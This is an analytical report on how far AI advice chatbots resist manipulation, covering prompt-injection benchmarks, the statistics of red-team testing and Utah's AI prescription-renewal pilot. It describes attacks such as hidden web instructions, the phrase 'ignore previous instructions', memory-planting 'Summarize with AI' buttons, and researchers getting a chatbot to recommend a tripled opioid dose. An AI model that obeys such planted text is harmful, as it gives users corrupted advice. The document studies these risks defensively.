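OpenAI and Anthropic now publish a good deal about prompt injection, and their recent models are clearly harder to attack than earlier ones. In OpenAI's own tests, resistance to instructions hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. These figures are averages per attempt, so if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 of them would still have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also ran these tests with an automated attacker whose approach it uses in training, so Astra had already been trained against similar attacks.

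The security firm Gray Swan provides an outside check with a benchmark of 1,810 attacks covering coding, tool use and computer use. An attacker allowed 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks date from April 2026 or earlier, months before Astra came out, so nobody designed them to beat it. By the standard Nasr and colleagues propose, the benchmark is a fixed list, and a determined attacker would probably do better.

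The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports still lower figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. No attack worked in 129 browser scenarios, and in a Gray Swan test the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The two companies may have used different attacks, so these numbers are not a sound basis for ranking Opus 5 above Astra. One of Anthropic's system cards also has sections on adaptive attackers and on a live bug bounty, which pays people for reporting successful attacks. The company's November card for its newest models again covers prompt injection, according to the contents listed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

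For someone seeking advice, the main weakness of the Gray Swan results is that they concern actions rather than advice. The test of Astra checked whether hidden instructions could make it steal or destroy data, damage a system or move money without permission. A model could refuse to do all of that and still repeat a false guideline that contains no instruction. OpenAI's card comes closest to testing advice in its long simulated conversations with difficult users about mental health and self-harm. That test measures how many of the model's messages comply with OpenAI's policies, which may not match what a psychiatrist would consider good advice.

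UK savers can't assume that the financial regulator has filled this gap, since the FCA doesn't regulate general-purpose chatbots.

### How the main studies measure up

All the studies below identify the route of the manipulation. "Partly" means the researchers did something close to the requirement, such as measuring people's choices without judging whether those choices were harmful.

| Study and manipulation | Attacker adapts | Whole product | Counts harm | Tests good evidence | Real users | Tests human advisers |
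|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez and colleagues: doctor's mistaken opinion | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Suttle and Lillis: competing legal arguments | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Lee and colleagues: altered patient messages | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lee, Jang and Choi: tampered messages and documents | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues: false medical statements | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
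| Sakib and colleagues: planted text in records | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues: operator's hidden goal | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Salvi and colleagues: sponsored products | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI and Gray Swan: hidden instructions to agents | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |

Studies omit a comparison with human advisers more often than any other requirement. Suttle and Lillis come closest, because they had law graduates rate the arguments, but the graduates didn't decide the cases. There is therefore almost no evidence on whether language models are easier to manipulate than the professionals they might replace, although there is plenty of evidence that people can manipulate them.

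Some of the other gaps are understandable, because adaptive attacks take time and researchers can't easily test a company's whole product without its help. The studies with real users had to use low stakes, such as an e-book, imaginary money or a bonus of about $1. But no study in the table combines an adaptive attacker with real users, so the effect of a persistent attacker on people's decisions is largely unknown.

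### Whether resistance can ever be proved

Critics can object that no test can prove that a model resists manipulation, because nobody can try every attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A test can show that a defence fails against a particular attack, but not that it will withstand attacks nobody has tried. Cryptographers avoid this problem by defining security against every possible attacker with limited computing power. It is hard to see how anyone could do the same for advice, since there is no precise definition of a misleading sentence.

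Passing a test doesn't prove that a model can't be manipulated, but we don't have that proof for human advisers either. Nobody has proved that a forged guideline couldn't fool a particular doctor, or that a bribe couldn't sway a particular solicitor, and their clients still have good reason to rely on them. It is more useful to test whether the model is easier to manipulate than whatever the person would otherwise rely on, and under what conditions. Nasr and colleagues don't count a defence as robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. That standard makes sense for software that guards secrets, but it seems too strict for choosing an adviser, because a defence that halves the amount of corrupted advice is worth having.

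A simple comparison of success rates would hide a difference between models and people. An attacker can rehearse against a public chatbot hundreds of times at almost no cost, then use whatever worked on everyone who asks the same question. A fraudster can't practise on a copy of a solicitor, and each failed attempt might be reported to the police. A fair comparison would give each attacker as many attempts as they could realistically make, perhaps one with the solicitor and several hundred with the chatbot. However, once someone discovers the attack, the developer can repair the chatbot for everybody, whereas a corrupt adviser can go on for years.

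A test can support a limited claim without proving that a model resists every attack. Suppose that 50 skilled people each spent 40 hours planting pages in a copy of the web, and none of them got a pension provider's chatbot to recommend an unsuitable transfer. The provider would have useful evidence about the risk from outsiders who plant web pages, but none about the risk from an employee who can edit the system prompt.

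## How much failure can be tolerated, and how many tests show it

A series of tests without failures rules out high failure rates but not low ones. Whether that is enough depends on what people would do without the model and how much a failure would harm them.

### What a clean run of tests rules out

Suppose a chatbot gives seriously wrong advice on an unknown share p of questions, and testers try n questions drawn at random. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run is unlikely when p is high, so testers can rule out any p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

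(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, if a model passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes 300 tests without a failure, and showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to eight widely used test suites for language models. The largest has 2,100 items, so a model with a perfect score on it could still have a failure rate as high as 0.14%. The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the ones that arise in use, the failure rate could be as high as 2.3%.

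A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and testers would then need about 475 tests to get back to 1%. Similar tests also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If testers write 30 questions and make ten versions of each, a model that handles one version will probably handle the other nine. As a rough approximation, Kaur applies the same correction as for correlated votes, dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, 300 tests provide as much evidence as about 158 independent ones, and the bound with no failures rises from 1% to 1.9%.

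When a model fails some items, a test may not show whether it meets the required standard. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models against current Australian clinical policy, required 95% of answers to be correct. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 127 of 137 right, or 92.7%. The confidence interval ran from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the model's true accuracy could be above or below the requirement. If it kept scoring 92.7%, the benchmark would need about 350 items to show that it fell short. The model's score was also the highest of 28, so it is more likely than the others to have been raised by luck.

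### Random questions and chosen attacks

The rule of three applies when the tests are a fair sample of the cases the chatbot will handle. Such a sample is a reasonable aim for ordinary mistakes, because patients don't choose their symptoms to exploit a model's weaknesses, but it is less reasonable for attacks, because attackers look for those weaknesses.

Suppose somebody could plant any of 100,000 passages in a web page, and 100 of them would make a chatbot recommend an unsuitable pension transfer. The failure rate on randomly chosen passages is 0.1%, so 300 random tests have a 74% chance of finding no failures. In that case, the testers would correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of passages work. But an attacker who finds a passage that works will use it every time, so the failure rate on that attacker's pages will be 100%.

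Kaur argues that passing every test on one set of cases doesn't limit how often a model might fail on another, unless something links the two. The 200 failed attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment would put the attack success rate there below 1.5%, but VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of single attempts worked in a graphical interface without safeguards.

Testers can still use the rule of three when people choose their attacks, but they have to count attackers instead of attempts. An expert who tries 100 passages, each based on the result of the last, has carried out one test in Kaur's sense. If 50 skilled people each spend a week on a chatbot and all fail, the rule suggests that at most about 6% of similar people would succeed in a week. This estimate doesn't cover people with more time or better methods.

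One failed attempt by a good attacker can be as strong evidence of safety as thousands of ordinary tests. In Kaur's illustration, an attacking team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so its failure to break a model divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on half that, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much. A failure by a team that breaks nearly every model, safe or unsafe, would be much weaker evidence, so an attack success rate alone is hard to interpret.

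### Repeated attempts

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%. Showing that would take about 5,800 tests with no successful attack.

The success rate of attacks on well-defended products can be near 1%. Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 1.4% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser with its improved safeguards on. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

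Real attempts are not fully independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan test, a single strong attack succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% of the time in 100. If attempts were independent, those rates would have been 38% and over 99%. The most likely explanation is that some targets fail after a few attempts while others resist almost every attack. Assuming independence therefore overstates how often repeated attempts succeed against a typical target. It could also understate how often an attacker succeeds by looking for an easy one.

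By the same arithmetic, someone who asks a chatbot 50 questions a year for ten years, with a 0.1% chance of seriously wrong advice each time, has a 39% chance of getting such advice at least once.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that the alternative to a model, perhaps a web search, gives seriously wrong answers in 10% of cases, and the model does so in 4% when nobody interferes. These figures are invented. Let q be the share of the model's answers that somebody has corrupted, and assume that every corrupted answer is seriously wrong. The model's overall error rate is then

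q + (1 − q) × 4% = 4% + 0.96q

This reaches 10% when q is 0.06 / 0.96, or 6.25%. The model is the better choice only when q is below that.

Exposure is the share of answers for which the model reads something an attacker has planted or altered. Multiplying exposure by the attack success rate gives the share of answers that are corrupted. The table gives the model's overall error rate for different combinations of the two. The top row uses the 94% success rate from Lee and colleagues' test of altered patient messages, and the other figures are invented.

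| Attack success | Exposure 0.1% | Exposure 1% | Exposure 10% | Exposure 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 4.1% | 4.9% | 13.0% | 49.1% |
| 30% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 6.9% | 18.4% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 6.4% |

At 1% exposure, even a model that gives way to nearly every attack is about twice as reliable as the alternative, but at 10% it is less reliable. If attacks succeed 94% of the time, the model keeps its advantage up to an exposure of about 6.6%, and a defence that halved the success rate would double that limit. If attacks succeeded less than 6.25% of the time, the model would keep its advantage at any exposure.

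The 10% for the alternative should also account for manipulation. A clinic that plants text for chatbots can also mislead people who search the web, and a friend may have read the same page. If manipulation makes the chatbot and the alternative worse by the same amount, it doesn't change which is better.

### Measuring exposure

The calculation depends as much on exposure as on attack success, but researchers have measured attack success dozens of times and have hardly measured exposure. The best evidence on planted instructions comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a colleague (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles, and found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in a million. If a chatbot read ten random pages for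 each answer, about one answer in 12,000 would involve a page with planted instructions.

Most of the instructions would not have corrupted advice even if a model had followed them. Many were commands to return random numbers or attempts to stop the model copying the page, and attempts to manipulate a reputation were less common. When Khodayari and colleagues asked models to summarise pages containing the instructions, closed-source models such as GPT followed them in 5 of 800 trials and small open models in 50 of 1,200.

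This is reassuring about hidden instructions on ordinary web pages, but it doesn't measure how often chatbots encounter misleading material when giving advice. Chatbots don't choose pages at random, and a search for tell-tale phrases can't find a page that makes false claims about a treatment. In the stem-cell test, nearly a quarter of chatbots' links went to businesses selling treatments, so exposure to sellers' material was thousands of times higher than 1 in 12,000.

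Planted text can also stay in the memory of a person's own chatbot. Microsoft (2026) found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the reader's chatbot with a message already written. The message asks for a summary and also tells the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source. One financial blog asked to be remembered as the "go-to source" on cryptocurrency and finance. If this works, a single click can affect the answer to every later question on the subject, so measuring exposure per click would be misleading. Microsoft found 50 such messages from 31 companies over 60 days, in industries that included finance, health and legal services. It did not report how many people had clicked or how many answers changed, and some of the messages no longer worked when it tested them.

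The companies that run chatbots could measure exposure much better, because they have records of what their models retrieve. They could take a random sample of real health questions and check every page behind the answers. The rule of three works well for such a sample because the questions are real. If the pages behind 3,000 answers contained no planted text, exposure would be below 0.1%, where the table shows that attack success barely matters. The result would depend on careful checking, because planted text that imitates a hospital guideline is easy to miss.

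### Severity, shared failures and growing exposure

The break-even calculation treats all serious errors alike. Let a corrupted answer do c times as much harm on average as an ordinary serious error. The model then loses its advantage when the share of corrupted answers reaches

(0.10 − 0.04) / (c − 0.04)

If half of corrupted answers are harmless and the rest are ordinary serious errors, c is 0.5 and the limit rises from 6.25% to 13%. If attackers aim for the most damaging mistakes and c is 3, the limit falls to 2%. Both cases are plausible. Planted documents in the MPIB benchmark often made answers moderately but not severely harmful, but a fraudster trying to take someone's pension would aim for a severe error.

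A low average error rate can also conceal a very high error rate on one subject. An exposure of 1% could mean that planted text affects one answer in a hundred at random, or that somebody has corrupted the main source on pension transfers and one question in a hundred is about pension transfers. The average error rate is 4.9% in both cases, below the alternative's 10%, but in the second case people who ask about pension transfers get seriously wrong advice about 94% of the time. A break-even calculation should therefore cover each subject separately.

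Because one attack can reach every user of a model, a long clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a million people ask a chatbot about pensions in a month when nobody attacks it, their conversations provide plenty of evidence about ordinary errors. But the whole month is close to a single observation on whether an attack will happen, and it provides no evidence about what would happen if one did.

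Exposure will probably rise as more people rely on chatbots. Suppose misleading pages would cost a clinic £1,000, and the clinic earns £500 from each patient it misleads. If the pages mislead one in every 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about the clinic's treatment, the clinic loses £500 when 1,000 people ask but makes £4,000 when 10,000 do. The model is equally resistant to manipulation in both cases, but the clinic has a reason to attack only in the second. An exposure rate measured while few people take a chatbot's advice will therefore understate the rate once many do.

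Google expects planted instructions to become more common and more sophisticated because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper. Its scans of the public web found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. That category covered data theft and file destruction. Google counted attempts to promote a business separately, so the 32% rise doesn't measure growth in slanted advice. The scans also left out most social media. Gavish (2026), also of Google, argues in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that nobody can solve this kind of problem once and for all. Measurements of exposure therefore need repeating.

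### Reversible and irreversible decisions

The tolerable failure rate also depends on what the person is about to do. Let B be what someone gains by acting on correct advice without checking it, L what they lose by acting on wrong advice, and p the chance that the advice is wrong. Acting without checking is worthwhile on average if (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which means that

p < B / (B + L)

The amounts below are invented. The last column gives the number of tests a model must complete without an error to show that its error rate is below the limit.

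| Decision | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Highest tolerable error rate | Clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the landlord a letter about a broken boiler | £100 | £200 | 33% | 8 |
| Transfer a guaranteed pension | £2,000 | £100,000 | 2% | about 150 |
| Stay at home with a sudden, severe headache | £50 | £2 million | 0.0025% | about 120,000 |

A tenant who sends a bad letter can send a better one next week, so a mediocre adviser is good enough for that task. Mistakes in other decisions, such as money transfers, may be permanent. Irreversible decisions also give the user no chance to learn from a mistake, and they attract fraudsters because victims can't get their money back. A chatbot's success on a letter-drafting test is therefore no evidence that people should use it for transfers.

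Hardly any adviser could meet the limit for the headache. In the invented comparison of 1,000 headaches, the specialist missed one emergency among about 950 people sent home, a rate about 40 times the limit. The limit therefore implies that someone with those symptoms should go to hospital whatever any adviser tells them. A specialist or model that misses the limit by this much isn't necessarily a poor adviser.

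Regulators can account for the stakes by demanding stronger evidence. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks approving an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5%, the regulator should require 915 tests without a failure. If both failure rates are ten times lower, the regulator should require 9,204.

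### How medicine and aviation set limits

Drug regulators face the same problem when a trial finds no case of a feared side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the risk, including for subgroups such as older patients. The limits for subgroups are much higher. If a chatbot passes 300 tests spread evenly over ten medical specialties, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1% overall but about 10% for each specialty. These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients a trial studied, for how long, and how thoroughly it looked for harm. Medicine has no single tolerable rate. Doctors accept side effects from cancer drugs that they would not accept from a headache pill, because going untreated is so much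 worse for a cancer patient.

Aviation has explicit limits. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, ties the acceptable probability of a failure to its consequences:

| Consequence of the failure | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Physical discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
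| Multiple deaths | about 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which gave one per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed the systems could fail catastrophically in no more than 100 ways, and divided this allowed rate equally among them.

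A pension provider could set limits for a chatbot in the same way. If human advisers gave seriously unsuitable advice to 1 client in 100, the provider might allow a tenth of that rate, 1 in 1,000, for failures caused by manipulation. If it divided that limit equally among five routes of manipulation, such as the system prompt and retrieved documents, each would be allowed 1 in 5,000 and would need about 15,000 tests without a failure. The 1 in 100 is invented, but the method starts from a risk people already accept, which seems better than picking a round number.

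No manufacturer could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour by testing, since it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and relies on analysis of the design and careful control of how engineers develop it. If an aircraft is lost only when two independent parts fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the probability of losing it in any given hour is 1 in 10 billion. The FAA warns that parts assumed to be independent may share a cause of failure, so engineers have to check for one. Multiplying failure rates in this way would be poorly suited to a language model that reviews another's advice, because models often make the same mistakes.

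The FAA normally does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Many chatbots would break this rule, because one edited line in a system prompt can change the advice to every customer. The FAA also limits its figures to hazards that are "statistically controllable", such as a part that wears out at a known rate. An attacker who looks for a chatbot's weak point and decides when to exploit it is a different kind of hazard, so a provider that borrowed the figures would still need separate evidence about attacks.

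## Limiting what bad advice can do, and who answers for it

A manipulated chatbot might persuade a saver to ask for a pension transfer, but where the law requires regulated advice first, the transfer can't go ahead on the chatbot's answer alone. Rules like this make it safer to rely on a model, even if the model is just as easy to manipulate. They limit what the advice can trigger, require someone to check it, or make someone liable when it goes wrong. The US state of Utah has tried all three together in a programme that lets an AI system renew prescriptions.

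### Prescription renewals in Utah

Many patients with long-term conditions need a doctor's approval to keep taking a drug they have taken for years. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), Utah's programme with Doctronic is the first state-approved one in the US that lets an AI system legally take part in these decisions. The law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah made an exception through a "regulatory sandbox", which suspends particular rules for one company for a limited time while the state collects evidence.

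ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how a renewal works. The patient confirms their identity on a website run by Doctronic, a New York health company, and a chatbot asks about their prescriptions and medical history. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. Each renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

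The system can renew only drugs on a list of about 190, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, and only if a licensed professional has already prescribed them. The list includes psychiatric drugs, birth control and treatments for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

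Physicians check less as Utah's pilot advances. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) describes the plan, and *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the size of the final sample.

| Phase | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Renewals soon after the system has issued them |
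| 3 | A random sample of 5% to 10% |

At first, Doctronic could leave phase 1 after 250 renewals in total, little more than one for each drug on the list. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the requirement is now 250 for each group of drugs, and the office must also approve the move. If a group's 250 renewals contained no serious errors, the rule of three would put its rate of serious errors below 1.2% with 95% confidence.

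### The dispute over Doctronic's public chatbot

Mindgard, a British firm that sells security tests for AI, examined Doctronic's public chatbot in January 2026 and published its findings in March. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that the researchers got the chatbot to triple the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and repeat false claims about vaccines. Mindgard says it reported the problem to Doctronic, which twice closed the report while the flaws remained.

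Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, replied that anyone can get a chatbot to produce unsafe text, but "that text doesn’t authorize a prescription" (MedCity News, *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*). He said Utah's refill system is built differently from the chatbot Mindgard tested. The refill system takes the drug from the patient's records, checks the dose against outside databases and sends unusual cases to a physician.

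This answer is convincing for OxyContin. The drug isn't on the list, and if ordinary software enforces the list, nothing a patient types can add to it. The limit would hold even if every attempt to manipulate the model succeeded. But outsiders know the refill system only from the company's description. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* concludes that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, but that conclusion doesn't cover people who try to manipulate the system.

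Pavelle's answer also covers only prescriptions. A person who asks the public chatbot how many of their own tablets to take can act on the reply without involving a pharmacist or doctor, so limiting what the system can do does little to protect people who only want its advice. However, Mindgard's researchers manipulated their own conversations, and Pavelle said this changed nothing for other users.

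Axios also warns that a user could alter the medical summaries the chatbot writes. Outside Utah, a licensed physician reviews every prescription before authorising it, but a physician who relies on a manipulated summary may miss the problem, as mostly happened in Hauke and colleagues' experiment. Pavelle says controlled substances stay off limits whatever a note contains, but that doesn't protect against a misleading note about a drug that isn't controlled.

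This worry is reasonable, but patients can already lie to doctors. The chatbot would make a lie more dangerous mainly by presenting it as a clinical note. The problem would be more serious if someone other than the patient could alter the summary, but Mindgard's reported findings don't show that. Doctronic could reduce the risk by showing the physician the patient's own answers and the pharmacy record next to the summary.

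### Drugs that are no longer safe

The list of approved drugs can't prevent the system from renewing a drug that has become unsafe for the patient. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, points out that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Renewing the same blood thinner at the same dose would still be within the system's limits, which prevent it from starting new treatments.

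The chatbot asks about side effects and changes in health, but a patient may not know about an ulcer or declining kidney function. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, researchers from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere note that public documents don't show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes, and they write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests.

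The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers whether to require access to patients' health records, and compares the information available in the pilot with what American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. That is the right comparison, because a doctor who approves a renewal between appointments may not open the patient's records either.

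### How the pilot has gone

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. Around that time, the AI office had heard of no serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefits.

The state later released results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician, according to ACDIS's *News: Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations at first and 97% after a second review. The second review therefore resolved about two-thirds of the initial disagreements in the system's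 favour. Doctronic employs the physicians who review renewals, so an outside panel might have agreed with the system less often.

Local journalists obtained less favorable figures. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or about a quarter. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If all the reviewed renewals were among those 600, that is at least 2% of those reviewed. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, thinks the system has been too cautious and often passes uncontroversial decisions to doctors, which fits the low completion rate. A system this cautious is safer but saves doctors less work.

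Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. Even if that is right, it is weak evidence about how the system would do alone. By the rule of three, zero events in 600 renewals is consistent with an adverse event rate as high as 0.5%, and where a physician checked the renewal first, the result reflects the physician's work as well as the system's. Events could also go unreported, since a patient whose blood thinner caused a bleed two months later might never connect it with the renewal. The state has begun its own review of the figures, using ten volunteer clinicians.

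The first term of the agreement ended in October, and the pilot was still running at the start of December. Utah has meanwhile approved three more health pilots that could eventually work without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). In one, the company Nolla Health may use an AI system to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first, and the company can apply to relax this only after they agree with the system at least 95% of the time. The AI office says it demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, which is a sensible way to decide how much authority to give a system.

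### Checks by professionals

A professional who approves everything provides no protection. In November 2026, Utah's AI office published a draft law that tries to define a proper check (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). A licensed professional would have to assess each output for the individual patient before it reaches them, and be free to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or letting the output go ahead unless somebody objects wouldn't count. By this definition, only phase 1 of Doctronic's pilot includes a proper check. The draft would still permit systems without one, but only in the sandbox.

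The draft also excludes review by a clinician who has too many outputs to check or too little time to check them. This could be the hardest part to enforce. A physician who must review 400 renewals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and employers have a reason to assign more. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, hopes that AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients.

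Fear of lawsuits could also make reviewers defer to the model. Nonalgorithmic reports an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Without AI in the case, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed with it, 72.9% did. The share fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. These were hypothetical cases, not real jury trials, but a doctor who knows the results has a reason to follow the AI even when it seems wrong. Physicians already give up some right answers when a model contradicts them, and fear of liability would make them do so more often. Telling juries how often the system raises false alarms might reduce this pressure.

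### Citation checks and second opinions

Citation checks catch invented sources more reliably than misdescribed ones. In a recent dispute, a woman without a lawyer cited "Carr v. Gateway" as a 2013 federal decision about employee benefits, and her opponent called it a hallucination. Bayles (2026), in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, found that a case of that name exists, but it is a consumer case that the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2011. Someone who searched only for the name might have concluded that the citation was fine.

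A second model can improve on the first one's answer, as in the NOHARM study, but the two often make the same mistakes. A user can get more from the second model by describing the problem from scratch, without pasting in the first answer, and by leaving out any letter or web page that may have misled the first model.

### Disclaimers

Developers can also have the model tell people to see a professional. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this more firmly when the problem is urgent. In July 2025, they gave 227 questions from real patients to four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3) and collected 908 responses. A doctor and a psychologist had classed 77 of the questions as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. GPT-4o then rated the strongest warning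 in each response on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice to see a professional.

All four models gave stronger warnings for more urgent questions, and 97% of the responses advised seeing a professional. Three models gave this advice without a condition such as "if it gets worse" in 88% or 89% of their responses, compared with 74% for DeepSeek. GPT-4o's ratings are approximate, because for some models they agreed only moderately with those of two doctors.

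The 97% is less reassuring than it sounds because GPT-4o also referred most of the patients with low-urgency questions. It gave a plain or urgent referral in 88% of its responses, which leaves only about 27 without one. Even if all 27 were answers to low-urgency questions, GPT-4o still told about 50 of those 77 patients to see a professional, although the raters thought online advice was enough to start with. A patient who gets the same advice for a mild rash and a worrying lump will probably learn to ignore it. The useful signal is whether the advice is "see a doctor" or "go now", and most of the models advised going now much more often for the urgent questions.

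Reis and colleagues measured what the models wrote, so the results don't show whether anybody followed the advice. They rated each response by its strongest warning, wherever it appeared, so a reply could have opened with home remedies and mentioned a doctor in its last line. Advice to see a doctor doesn't help someone who is asking a chatbot because they can't see one. A better disclaimer would say what the answer depends on, such as whether a headache came on suddenly.

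### Who is liable for a wrong prescription

When a doctor wrongly renews a drug, the patient can complain to a licensing board or sue, and an insurer usually pays. Utah's AI office says this remains true in its pilots. A licensed physician's name is on every prescription, the company must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself, and it may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

Others describe Doctronic's terms differently. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the terms disclaim liability for the system. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers report that the terms deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require patients to arbitrate claims individually. The accounts may be compatible if the state doesn't regard a cap as a broad disclaimer or if the terms have changed. But even a patient with a right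 to sue may struggle to find a lawyer if the contract caps damages.

Utah's draft law would make it much clearer who is liable. If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, anyone who controls the system could be sued like a health-care provider, and the patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. A clinician who relied on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care, unless a reasonable colleague could have detected the error. No sandbox agreement could waive malpractice liability. The draft is for the 2027 session and may change.

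Federal rules are less clear. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions. Doctronic regards its system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

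### Liability for legal and financial advice

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice are not in a pilot, and no professional has taken responsibility for the answer. In the US, only lawyers may practise law, but it is unsettled whether a chatbot that drafts a claim is practising law. In an earlier case, a federal court in Missouri let customers sue LegalZoom, whose software filled in legal forms. The judge wrote that using a computer program instead of pen and paper "does not change the essence of the transaction".

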